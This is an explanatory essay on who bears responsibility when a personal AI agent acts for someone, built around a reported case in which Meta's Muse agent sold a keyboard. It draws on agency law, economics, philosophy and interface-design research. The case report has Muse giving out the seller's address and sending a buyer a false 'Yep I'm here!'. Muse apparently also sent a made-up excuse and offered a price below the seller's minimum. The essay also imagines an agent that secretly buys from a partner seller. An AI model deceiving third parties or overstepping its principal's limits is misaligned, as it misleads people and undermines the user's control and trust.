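# Moral responsibility when an AI agent acts on a person's behalf

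## From software that reminds to software that acts

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, using tools and accounts that someone has given it. A personal agent does this for one person. It reads their mail, answers messages under their name, and books, buys and sells for them. Older assistants mostly told people things, such as that a meeting starts in ten minutes or a bill is due, and left them to act.

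To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fitting target of blame, praise or a demand for an explanation because of it. It is usually clear who acted when software only reminds a person to do something, but much less clear when an agent makes a promise in a person's name that the person neither wrote nor saw.

### The keyboard sale

On 26 September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, an AI agent Meta had launched earlier that month, run his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He was selling a used Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard. *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！”曝Meta Muse「替人办事」翻车*, a Chinese account from CSDN that draws on his screenshots, gives the asking price as 15 Canadian dollars. Robb told the Associated Press that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you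 share*).

Robb had earlier entered his pickup address on his Marketplace profile, and when he first let Muse into that profile he chose "always allow". That is a standing permission, which a person gives once for a whole class of future actions. The alternative is per-action approval, where the software asks before each action. Robb has said he expected a mix of the two, with Muse answering enquiries freely but checking with him before it accepted an offer or gave out his address. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he later learned that the permission covered a reply template that already included the address.

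Muse accepted a buyer's offer that Robb called "lowball"; the Associated Press report does not give the price. In messages, the seller's side told the buyer that the keyboard was for pickup only, and they agreed on pickup between eight and ten that evening. When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave it to him.

The times below come from a message Muse sent Robb late that night, which *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes from a screenshot. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and messaged several times, but Robb was out. At 9:27 a reply went out from Robb's account: "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down. The buyer, who had driven half an hour to get there, left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

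At 10:27 the buyer received an apology saying that something had come up, that the wasted trip was the seller's fault, and that the keyboard was still there if he wanted to try another day. CSDN attributes this message to Robb. Constantin reports that Muse told Robb it had already sent an apology from his account, with an offer to try again another day. The two descriptions match so closely that they probably refer to the same message, and Muse more likely wrote it than Robb did. An onlooker can't easily tell, because both post under Robb's name. If Muse did write it, "something had come up" was the second untrue thing it had told the buyer within an hour.

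Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him. The buyer said he would go through with the deal only if Robb brought him the keyboard, though the two later made amends. Muse had also made an error with another of Robb's items, apparently suggesting to a buyer that Robb would accept 100 dollars less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error to Grantham-Philips and offered no further comment.

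Meta took a different position on the address. David Singleton, of Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports the company had consistently found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, saying Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already at the building. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Singleton's reply described other people's cases and left Robb's unresolved. She also thought Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one it had.

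The later reporting mostly supports the second possibility. According to EconoTimes, Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb himself now traces the disclosure to "always allow", so the two sides may agree on the facts. Muse asked for permission once, when Robb connected it, and not again for this buyer, price or evening. Robb's remaining complaint is about how much that one permission covered. The "Yep I'm here!" reply is a separate matter, because permission to send replies did not make that one true.

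Much of the story rests on Robb's word alone. Only he can attest that he knew nothing of the deal and expected another check. He is also the source for the claims that Muse did not ask him before the buyer arrived and that Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. Muse, an AI model, wrote the timeline as a summary of its own conduct, and Robb posted it publicly. The exchange with the buyer is better supported. EconoTimes reports that *The Guardian* reviewed messages from it and put the wait at about 20 minutes, which fits the times in Muse's summary.

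### Five steps, with one message

The principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, here Robb. A third party, such as the buyer, is anyone else whom the agent's actions affect, except the agent's makers. Delegation is giving another a task with some discretion over how to do it. Scheduling an email for nine o'clock is therefore not delegation, because the software has no choices to make.

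A reply to the buyer might read, "Yes, still available, you can pick it up tonight," followed by the address. Software can contribute to that message in at least five ways.

| Step | Who chooses the content | Who triggers the sending | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reminds | The principal | The principal | The principal, by doing nothing |
| 2. Drafts | The software proposes, the principal settles | The principal | The principal, by not sending |
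| 3. Sends after approval | The software, subject to the principal's changes | The principal, by approving | The principal, by refusing or not answering |
| 4. Sends and reports | The software | The software | Nobody in time for this message; the principal can stop the next |
| 5. Sends without reporting | The software | The software | The principal, only by limiting the permission beforehand or by happening to look |

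At the first step, the software reminds Robb that a buyer is waiting for a reply. It has some influence because it chooses which of twenty unread messages to bring up, but Robb writes the whole reply himself. At the second step, the software drafts the reply, and Robb can remove the address before he sends it.

Steps two and three can feel identical to the person tapping the button, but the software can do different things in each. A drafting tool needs no access to the account, while a tool that sends after approval has that access all the time. A rule in its design keeps it from sending early. Such rules have settings, and one tap on "Always allow" moves a whole class of messages from the third step to the fourth or fifth.

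The default reverses between the third step and the fourth. Up to step three, nothing goes out if Robb is asleep or on a train, but from step four on, everything goes out unless he intervenes. The report that separates the last two steps is useful only to the extent that it gives him time to act. A notice at six o'clock that a stranger would visit between eight and ten would have let Robb cancel or go home. By his account, the notice came when the buyer was already at the door or later, and by then he could do little except apologise.

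These steps classify messages, so a single product can be at several steps at once. Muse was at the third step for some of what it did and beyond it for Marketplace replies.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, sets out ten levels of automation for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At level one the person does the whole job; at level five the computer acts if the person approves; at level seven it acts and must report afterwards. At level eight it reports only if asked, at level nine only if it decides to, and at level ten it also decides whether to do the job at all. Drafting sits around level three or four, and the last of the five steps covers the top three levels. Robb's evening looks most like level nine. Level six, which has no counterpart in the table, has the computer announce what it is about to do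 and give the person time to veto it. For example, a reply could go out in ten minutes unless Robb objects, which might have suited the keyboard sale well.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), rank agents in five levels by the role left to the user. Operators direct the work and call on the agent when they want it. Collaborators share the planning and the work with it. Consultants give advice and preferences while the agent leads. Approvers hear from the agent only when it is stuck or has reached something consequential, and observers can only watch or switch it off. An approver has handed over far more than someone who approves every message at step three. Robb thought he was an approver, but the software treated him as an observer. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.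 The keyboard sale supports this, since the same model with a different setting would have asked first.

Policy and product marketing most often use a coarser vocabulary. A human is in the loop when they must approve each action, on the loop when they can watch and intervene, and out of the loop when they do neither while the agent acts. The principal is in the loop at the first three steps and out of it at the fifth. Step four is harder to classify. Robb could in principle have opened his Marketplace inbox at 9:20 and seen the buyer's messages, so a designer might say he was on the loop, but he was out for the evening and didn't know there was anything to watch. How much control even a person in the loop has depends on how people approve things in practice.

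### What personal agents can do in late 2026

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, on phones and the web, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as free for most of what people need. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that Meta designed it to be more proactive than a typical chatbot and to run for longer. It works on its own machine in Meta's cloud, so it continues after the user closes the app. Kantra's *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can book travel, negotiate, fill out forms and pay for purchases without constant supervision. It pays with a card number generated for each transaction. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, it asks the user before sending an email or spending money. In the keyboard case, by that description,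 Muse would have asked before emailing a stranger where to come that evening, but it sent the same words in a Marketplace message without asking.

OpenAI's equivalents, called dots, are "always on" helpers that people can connect to ChatGPT and to workplace programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. They too run on dedicated cloud computers. Grantham-Philips explains that these agents use the same language models as chatbots but run in a loop, which lets them take further steps when the user is not looking. This loop is the software's own cycle of acting and checking the result, and is unrelated to the human one above. OpenClaw, by contrast, is an open-source agent that Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. People install it on their own computers, choose which AI model drives it, and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram.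 No single company controls its permissions, so whoever sets it up must make more of the choices that Meta made for Robb.

What any of these agents can do depends heavily on what a person connects to it. In her interview with Grantham-Philips, Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compared using one to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list." That access can include other people's information. An agent that reads an inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to that.

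### Control, knowledge and kinds of responsibility

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible only if they had control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who treated force and ignorance as the two things that make an act involuntary in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

At 9:27 that evening Robb met neither condition in any ordinary way. He did not choose the words "Yep I'm here!" and did not know that anyone was waiting. But people often answer for a result because of something they did earlier, like a driver who sets out exhausted and falls asleep at the wheel. Robb's earlier act was choosing "always allow", and he had full control over that choice. It is less clear whether he met the knowledge condition. He knew that Muse would send replies, but should he have known that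 a reply could carry his address and bring someone to his building?

Robb's ignorance about the address seems partly his own doing, since sellers enter a pickup address so that buyers can learn it. But the prompt was about messages, and few people would take it as permission to arrange visits. If Meta rewords the prompt, as Robb expects, that will lend his reading some support. His ignorance about the false "Yep I'm here!" hardly seems his own doing, since a reasonable person who gave permission to reply would not expect invented statements about where they are.

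Meta had a different kind of control, because it decided what the permission covered and which actions would trigger a separate check. It knew nothing about this buyer, but it knew such things could happen, and its help pages warn that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". It is debatable how far a general warning shifts responsibility from the company to the user. Philosophers disagree about whether cases like this can leave a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

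There are also different kinds of responsibility, and the buyer's complaint against Robb shows why it helps to distinguish them. The most familiar kind is blame. To blame Robb is to hold the wasted evening against him as a fault, which is roughly what the buyer did by giving him a negative rating. The buyer rated Robb because his was the only name visible. If Robb neither knew nor should have known, the blame was mistaken, though understandable.

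Answerability is the duty to give others an explanation, whether or not one is to blame. Robb could be innocent and still owe the buyer an explanation, because the invitation came from his account and concerned his keyboard. The 10:27 apology seemed to provide one. But if Muse wrote it, the buyer instead got a made-up excuse from the software whose behavior needed explaining.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or honor a deal, and it can exist without moral fault. An employer may have to pay for a crash that a careful, well-trained delivery driver caused on the job, even though the employer did nothing wrong. Likewise, showing that Robb was blameless would not be enough to settle whether the buyer could have insisted on the keyboard at the price Muse accepted.

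## What law, economics and philosophy say about acting for another

Lawyers have worked out when one person's act binds another, economists have studied when people benefit from delegating a decision, and philosophers have tried to explain how one person's act can count as another's. Nearly all of them had human delegates in mind, so some of their work may not hold for an agent like Muse.

### Agency in law

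The usual starting point is the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Institute's Restatements summarise rules that courts have developed case by case. Canadian law would probably govern Robb's sale, but its basic concepts are much the same.

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal shows that he wants the agent to act on his behalf and under his control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first. It needs no contract or payment, so a friend who sells your bicycle as a favor is your agent.

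An agent's authority is the power to bind the principal. The agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it. Wishes the principal never conveyed do not count. Since nobody can spell out every step of a task, actual authority includes implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) give the example of an assistant told at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything, and the assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The boss had mentioned urgency and set no budget, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive service.

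Suppose Robb had told a human assistant, "Always answer my buyers for me," and his pickup address was already on the profile. The assistant could reasonably have thought that the job included giving the address to a buyer who had agreed to collect. It is more doubtful that the job included accepting a low offer. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent with unclear instructions sometimes has a duty to go back and ask, and an offer well below the asking price seems a good reason to do so. The assistant would clearly have had no authority to send the false "Yep I'm here!"

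Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a shorter paper by the same pair, gives a job title, a business card and an email signature as examples of sources of such a belief. A supplier who sees "VP of Operations" on a business card and in an email signature can usually hold the company to a large contract, even if the company had privately forbidden the VP to sign it.

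The Toronto buyer formed no belief about anyone's authority, because he thought he was writing to Robb. Agency law's rules for hidden parties mostly deal with a hidden principal. If a buyer doesn't know that the seller is acting for someone else, the buyer may hold the seller to the deal, since the seller is the only party whose reliability the buyer could judge. The Toronto buyer, by contrast, could see Robb's name but didn't know about the agent. Estoppel fits his situation better. Under that rule, someone who carelessly leads another person to believe that a transaction is on their account can be liable if that person justifiably acts on the belief and loses by it. The buyer drove half an hour because he held such a belief, and whether Robb carelessly caused it depends on what Robb should have understood "always allow" to mean.

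A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, explains that this binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. The principal must know all the material facts and make clear which act he is adopting, though courts can sometimes infer consent, for instance when he knowingly keeps the benefit of the deal. She also sees a risk of unfairness, because a seller who can take his time to ratify can wait to see whether a better offer arrives, while the buyer believes he has a deal and stops looking.

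This is one reason it matters who wrote the 10:27 apology. If Robb wrote it, knowing the price Muse had accepted, then telling the buyer the keyboard was still there looks something like ratification. If Muse wrote it, Robb ratified nothing, because an agent can't approve its own unauthorised act. Even if Robb wrote it, ratification may not be possible, because Muse wrote to the buyer as Robb and didn't present itself as anyone's agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* summarises a dispute over an advertising text in which a US appeals court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender that was not their agent.

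Agents also owe their principals duties of loyalty, care and obedience. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit throughout, without secret profits or side deals. Care means working with the competence and diligence normal for that kind of agent. Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within actual authority. Kolt adds a duty to tell the principal what the principal would want to know. A human assistant who had arranged for a stranger to visit that evening, and mentioned it only when the stranger was at the door, would have breached this duty and probably the duty of care. Disloyalty is harder to establish, because the assistant would have given out the address to complete Robb's own sale.

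### What a program lacks

According to the Restatement's official commentary, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because only a person can be either. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, which includes companies. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much like a dog that a robber uses as a weapon.

In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell notes that the commentary limits this to programs available "at present", and thinks it is time to revisit it. Powell thinks the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, whereas newer systems can handle surroundings and events that nobody specified in advance. Powell would recognise such systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. If the law does not do this, a system could instead direct a limited liability company with no human members, and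 the company would be the legal person.

Personhood alone would not be enough. A human agent agrees to the relationship, while Muse never accepted Robb's instructions in that sense and could not turn the job down. A human agent can also pay what they owe. Riedl and Desai explain that an assistant who spends $150 when the limit is $100 may owe the extra $50, and Muse has no money to pay it.

Lawyers rely on such debts partly to keep agents honest, but this works only on agents who mind losing money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that developers could program software to care about its own resources, but would then create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control.

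Cheong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents Aren't Agents* that an AI agent could not be loyal to one principal even if it had personhood. It takes instructions from the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user, and these instructions can conflict. Riedl and Desai show how such a conflict could harm a user without the user noticing. A user asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never hear of the cheaper offer. A human buyer who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. A company can easily arrange this in software by putting standing instructions ahead of the user's in text the user never sees.

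Undivided loyalty to the user would not be safe either. Cheong and colleagues imagine a seller who tells an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as well maintained. A human agent could lose their license or be sued, so even one with few scruples has a reason to refuse. Software faces neither penalty, and will refuse only if somebody, usually the provider, has trained or programmed it to. The provider's influence, which divides an agent's loyalty, therefore also stops it from helping with a fraud.

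The classic bad agent is a chief executive who serves himself at the shareholders' expense, but Kolt observes that the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence. Muse gained nothing by telling the buyer that Robb was in, and may have lacked the information that he had gone out. According to *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, an account of programs that stand in for people, human surrogates are often responsible for gathering and updating the information they need, whereas the quality of a computer's information depends on the program and on the person it serves. A human assistant would have phoned Robb before answering. If Muse had no step for checking with him, then either its designers should have added one or Robb should have told Muse that he was going out. It seems unreasonable to expect that of Robb, who didn't know he had a visitor.

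If the program cannot be the legal agent, the company behind it might be. Wu (2026) takes this view in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary on computer-access law, and would ask on whose behalf the software was acting. By that test, Muse was acting for Robb all evening, however badly things went. Cheong and colleagues are more hesitant. They would treat a firm that uses AI to pitch manuscripts to publishers as the author's agent, but they see no agency relationship when the coding tool Cursor updates a user's blog, because Cursor works under the user's name and not its own. Muse looks more like Cursor, since it replied from Robb's account. The buyer could then complain about Robb or the software, but neither would be a legal agent.

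### The doctrines as a design brief

Desai and Riedl accept that software cannot consent and does not fear penalties. They argue that engineers can still treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet by other means, because it records centuries of experience with how delegation goes wrong.

In some respects software is easier to hold to the rules than a person. A human assistant can ignore a $100 spending limit, but a payment system with the same limit will decline the card. Desai and Riedl make a similar comparison about information. The law can require a human agent to report to the principal, but the agent has far more room to disobey than a program built to report.

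Loyalty and disclosure need a different method. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, so that they behave acceptably in situations their instructions don't cover. Riedl and Desai would also train agents to be loyal to the user, except where that would break the law, and to be open with third parties about whom they are acting for. Kolt discusses a stricter approach, presuming that an agent is disloyal until it can explain how its actions serve the user.

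Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, draws five conditions from ideas about delegation in organisations: the user must authorise the delegated activities and be able to withdraw them; the authority must have clear limits; the user must be able to follow what the agent did and why; the user must be able to interrupt or reverse it; and delegation should not weaken the user's own ability to judge and supervise. Robb's complaint about "always allow" falls under the second condition. The last has no real counterpart among an agent's legal duties, since a lawyer who does all your paperwork for twenty years wrongs nobody if you forget how to do it.

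The case for borrowing from the law in this way is strongest where technical limits can prevent or undo an agent's mistakes, but much of ordinary life lies outside those limits. Riedl and Desai rely heavily on the safeguards of online commerce, where sellers check accounts and card companies can reverse a mistaken purchase. They concede that an agent can negotiate and make promises before any of these safeguards apply. The keyboard sale never got further than promises, and the buyer lost an evening that a card refund could not restore.

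Loyalty is harder still, because the company that would have to train an AI agent to be loyal may profit from not doing so. A court can order a disloyal human agent to hand over the profits, but a design principle gives the user no comparable remedy unless a law backs it.

### When delegation pays

Economists use "agency" more widely than lawyers in some ways and more narrowly in others. Powell quotes *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, which defines agency as a contract to have someone perform a service that involves "delegating some decision-making authority to the agent". This definition does not include fiduciary duties. Economists are interested in the cost of the arrangement, which includes both the harm an agent does by pursuing other goals and the expense of supervising the agent.

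Much of this cost comes from what the principal cannot see. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal doesn't, as when a job applicant knows his own competence better than the employer does. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is a classic study of how to pay an agent whose effort the principal cannot observe. Robb had both problems, because he did not know how far Muse would take his permission and did not see how Muse used it.

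The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring. Bonuses don't work on software that doesn't want money. Monitoring looks more promising, because software can keep a complete record at almost no cost. But someone has to read the record in time to act on it, and Kolt doubts that people can keep up with agents that work much faster than they do. Robb received Muse's timeline of the keyboard sale only after the sale had failed.

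With all these costs, why delegate at all? The simplest model gives an answer in a few lines. Suppose Robb must set a price, and the best price, *x*, depends on demand he can't observe. He knows only that *x* has an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *σ*. If he sets a price *p*, his loss is the square of the miss, (*p* − *x*)², so large mistakes hurt much more than small ones. His expected loss from any fixed price is

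*σ*² + (*p* − *m*)².

The best he can do alone is choose the average, *p* = *m*, which makes the second term zero and leaves a loss of *σ*², the variance.

Now suppose an agent who has read all the messages, and so knows *x*, sets the price. The agent has a bias, perhaps an eagerness to close the sale, and always misses the best price by an amount *b*. The loss is then *b*², whatever *x* is. Robb should therefore delegate whenever the bias is smaller than the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 3 dollars, his average loss from deciding alone is 9. He should delegate to an agent that prices 2 dollars too low, because the loss is only 4, but not to one that prices 4 dollars too low, because the loss is 16.

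Theorists still build on these squared losses. In *Random Cap* (2026), the principal can commit in advance to rules that restrict the agent's choice, instead of either deciding alone or giving the agent full discretion. For example, a seller might say, "Get what you can, but never less than twelve dollars." In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the agent's bias can change with circumstances, so an agent might underprice a keyboard by two dollars and a laptop by two hundred. Both models assume that the agent will respect the limit, but Muse apparently did not respect the minimum price on Robb's other item.

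Kolt's point about competence matters because the basic model also assumes that the agent reads the situation correctly. Suppose the agent's reading of the best price is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of *e*, and the agent acts on that reading without allowing for the error. The expected loss becomes *b*² + *e*². With a bias of 2 and an error of 2.5, the loss is 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, and Robb would do better alone. Training an agent to be loyal reduces only *b*², so even an agent with no bias is a bad choice here if its error exceeds 3.

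The model's largest omission is that it counts only Robb's loss, so the buyer's drive doesn't count at all. Suppose delegating leaves Robb with a loss of 4 and the buyer with a loss of 6. Their total loss is 10, more than the 9 Robb would have lost by acting himself, yet he still gains by delegating. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley regards preventing this as the main purpose of the legal rules, which let people act through agents but don't let them escape the consequences of that choice.

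The model also leaves out blame. It treats a loss of 4 the same whether Robb or the agent caused it. In practice, the buyer cares a good deal whether Robb misled him or had no idea he was coming. Robb may care too, and some people might delegate an unpleasant task so that they can say they didn't do it.

### When one party's act counts as another's

Even if Robb's permission covered the message agreeing to the pickup, that does not settle whether Robb agreed to it. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives an account of cases like this in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014). His central example is a spokesperson. When she reads out a statement, the organisation announces something, even though nobody else in it is speaking.

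On Ludwig's account, being a spokesperson is a status that depends on acceptance, much as a banknote is money because people treat it as money. A spokesperson's words count as the organisation's because the people involved accept a rule to that effect. If nobody accepted the rule, she would be speaking only for herself. The members created the role and maintain it, so what she does in it expresses their agency as well as her own.

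Software can qualify more easily here than in agency law. If what matters is acceptance by the people involved, a program could perhaps be a proxy, just as a banknote can be money without consenting to it, owning anything or being a legal person. The comparison is imperfect, because a spokesperson understands her role and speaks in order to fulfil it, and it is debatable whether anything in Muse corresponds to that. Muse also differs from a pen, though some would prefer to call both tools, because people who write with a pen choose the words.

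Robb accepted that Muse's replies would go out as his, but he says he had not accepted that Muse could settle a sale without him. The buyer did not know that Muse was involved, so it is hard to see how he could have accepted Muse as a proxy.

Perhaps the buyer accepted a more general practice, in which people who trade on Marketplace treat a message from an account as the owner's without asking who typed it. A husband or an assistant might have typed it, just as a secretary may have written a letter that her boss signed. On this view, the buyer didn't need to know about Muse.

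I'd be too quick to leave it there, one might say, and rightly.

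## How an assistant decides whether to remind, ask or act

If Muse had checked with Robb before agreeing to the pickup, it would hardly matter whether the buyer had accepted a proxy. Long before a program could sell a keyboard, designers were arguing about how much programs should do without being asked.

### The dispute between Maes and Shneiderman

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) prints excerpts from two conference debates on the matter that year between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", a term he introduced in 1982 for interfaces where users see the options on the screen, point at one, and get an immediate, reversible result. In his FilmFinder program, films appeared as dots on a chart of year against popularity, and users dragged sliders to filter them. He argued that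 people who can see what their actions do feel in control and will take responsibility for them. He expected responsibility to be the central issue of the debate.

Maes wanted software that learned a person's habits, took the initiative and kept working while its user did something else. She thought people would have to delegate because the web changed all the time, new users had little training, and people had more to keep track of than they could manage. Better interfaces would not remove the need. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, and she didn't mind leaving the details to a mechanic who did the job tolerably well.

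Kasbah, a project from her laboratory, closely resembles Robb's case. It was a marketplace where software agents bought and sold second-hand books and CDs for their owners. In Maes's example, the owner tells the agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, go no lower than $9, and hold firm until near the end of two months. That owner has decided far more in advance than Robb did with one tap, and a poor bargain costs a few dollars at most. Maes told a questioner that she chose problems where errors would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. Muse can make much more expensive errors than Kasbah could.

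Shneiderman complained that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines human responsibility by making the computer look responsible. He wanted it to be clear that programmers or operators cause computer failures. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but did not see why the problem was specific to agents. Her answer fits Kasbah better than Muse. She also held that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take back control, and Robb had little chance to do either that evening.

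Shneiderman gave a smaller example involving his own camera. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, had used it to photograph one of the debates, and most of the pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that the autofocus worked from a narrow area in the center of the frame. Shneiderman accepted part of the responsibility for not explaining this. He thought Wexelblat might also be partly responsible as the direct user, and the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback. Robb was in much the same position as Wexelblat, having used a setting without knowing what it covered.

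Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer by the end of their debate. Maes said that agents complement a good interface, and Shneiderman accepted clever automation behind the interface as long as what the user sees stays predictable. They left open how a program should decide, at a given moment, whether to act.

### Horvitz's calculation

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) offers a way for an assistant to decide whether to remind, ask or act. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents the paper to students as the "foundational framework" for software that acts unprompted.

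Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tested his ideas on LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Its developers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, and it kept learning from whether the user opened the calendar after reading a message.

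Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether he wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for him to correct. Asking also reminded the user of a meeting he might have overlooked. If LookOut couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz preferred software to do less and get it right. It also waited before offering help with a long message, since people took longer to read those.

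An assistant can choose whether to remind, ask or act by calculating each option's expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is, then multiplies each number by the outcome's probability and adds the results. In an invented example, an agent has a message ready to send, and *p* is the probability that the user wants it sent.

| Option | If the user wants the message | If the user doesn't | Expected utility |
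|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.9*p* − 0.1 |
| Send | 1 | −9 | *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 |

An assistant that asks before sending a message makes the user stop and answer. That makes asking slightly worse than sending the message straight away if the user wants it sent, and the interruption is the only harm if they don't.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9*p* − 0.1 is above zero, which means *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Sending is better than asking when 10*p* − 9 is greater than 0.9*p* − 0.1, which simplifies to 9.1*p* > 8.9, or *p* above about 97.8%. The agent should ask when *p* is between these two thresholds.

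All such thresholds follow one formula. Let *b* be what the bolder option gains over the more cautious one if the user wants the message, and *c* what it loses by comparison if he doesn't. The bolder option is better when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

When the agent chooses between sending and asking, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 8.9, so the confidence it needs before sending is again 97.8%. The threshold is this high because the loss from a mistake is more than forty times the benefit of not asking.

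Suppose the user is on a plane and can't answer. The agent must either send the message or leave it, and sending is worth 10*p* − 9, which is above zero when *p* is above 90%. At 95%, asking would be worth 0.755, sending 0.5 and leaving the message 0, so the agent should ask if it can and send if it can't. Sending is the best option left when the agent can't ask, even though it may seem backwards to give an agent more freedom when it can't reach its user.

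The table questionably gives a wanted message its full value of 1 even if the agent sent it without permission. Some people feel delegation regret, meaning they regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the task well. If that lowers the value of a wanted message sent without permission to 0.7, sending is never better than asking, however high *p* is.

### Whose losses count

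Horvitz wrote that software should act on its own only when acting has greater expected value "for the user" than not acting. That was reasonable for LookOut, whose mistakes mostly cluttered the user's own screen. But a message also affects its recipient, whom the table above leaves out.

Suppose an unwanted message also lowers its recipient's utility by 10, perhaps because he drives across town for nothing. The total utility of an unwanted message falls from −9 to −19, and the expected utility of sending becomes 20*p* − 19. The threshold above which sending beats asking rises from 97.8% to about 99%, which roughly halves the chance of a mistake that the agent may accept, from 2.2% to 1%. If the agent can't ask, the threshold for sending rises from 90% to 95%. At 93%, an agent that counts only its user's interests sends the message and expects a gain of 0.3, but the same message has an expected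 loss of 0.4 when the recipient's interests are included.

Asking doesn't always help the recipient either. Say Robb wants to tell a buyer, falsely, that someone else has offered more, and the lie harms the buyer by 2. Sending the message is then worth −1 when Robb wants it and far less when he doesn't, so no value of *p* justifies sending it. If the agent asks, Robb approves the message and it still deceives the buyer. Asking stops only the messages Robb doesn't want sent, so it protects the buyer only when Robb would have refused.

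Whoever sets the utilities therefore decides whose losses count. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. A company that sells an agent also has its own reasons to prefer some values. For example, it may worry that frequent questions make the product tiresome. If it rates asking at 0.5 for a wanted message and −0.5 for an unwanted one, the agent asks only when *p* lies between 50% and about 94%. The agent then sends some messages that it would have asked about before, although neither the user nor the recipient has become more tolerant of mistakes. The user might find a setting to change this, but the recipient has none.

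### How current agents choose

Horvitz noted that designers or users can set thresholds directly instead of calculating them, but that any threshold they choose implies a set of utilities, even if no one has written them down. "Always allow" sets the threshold for acting at zero for a whole class of messages, which makes sense under the formula only if an unwanted message does no harm or never occurs.

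Muse combines several kinds of control, the most basic of which is access. Meta lets people choose which apps Muse connects to and whether it can send email or only read it. Axios reports that a user can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Robb could perhaps have limited Muse to a single sale, if the Marketplace prompt offered him that choice.

Muse also requires fresh approval for emails and purchases, but it carries out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. The executives who spoke to Axios worried that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex.

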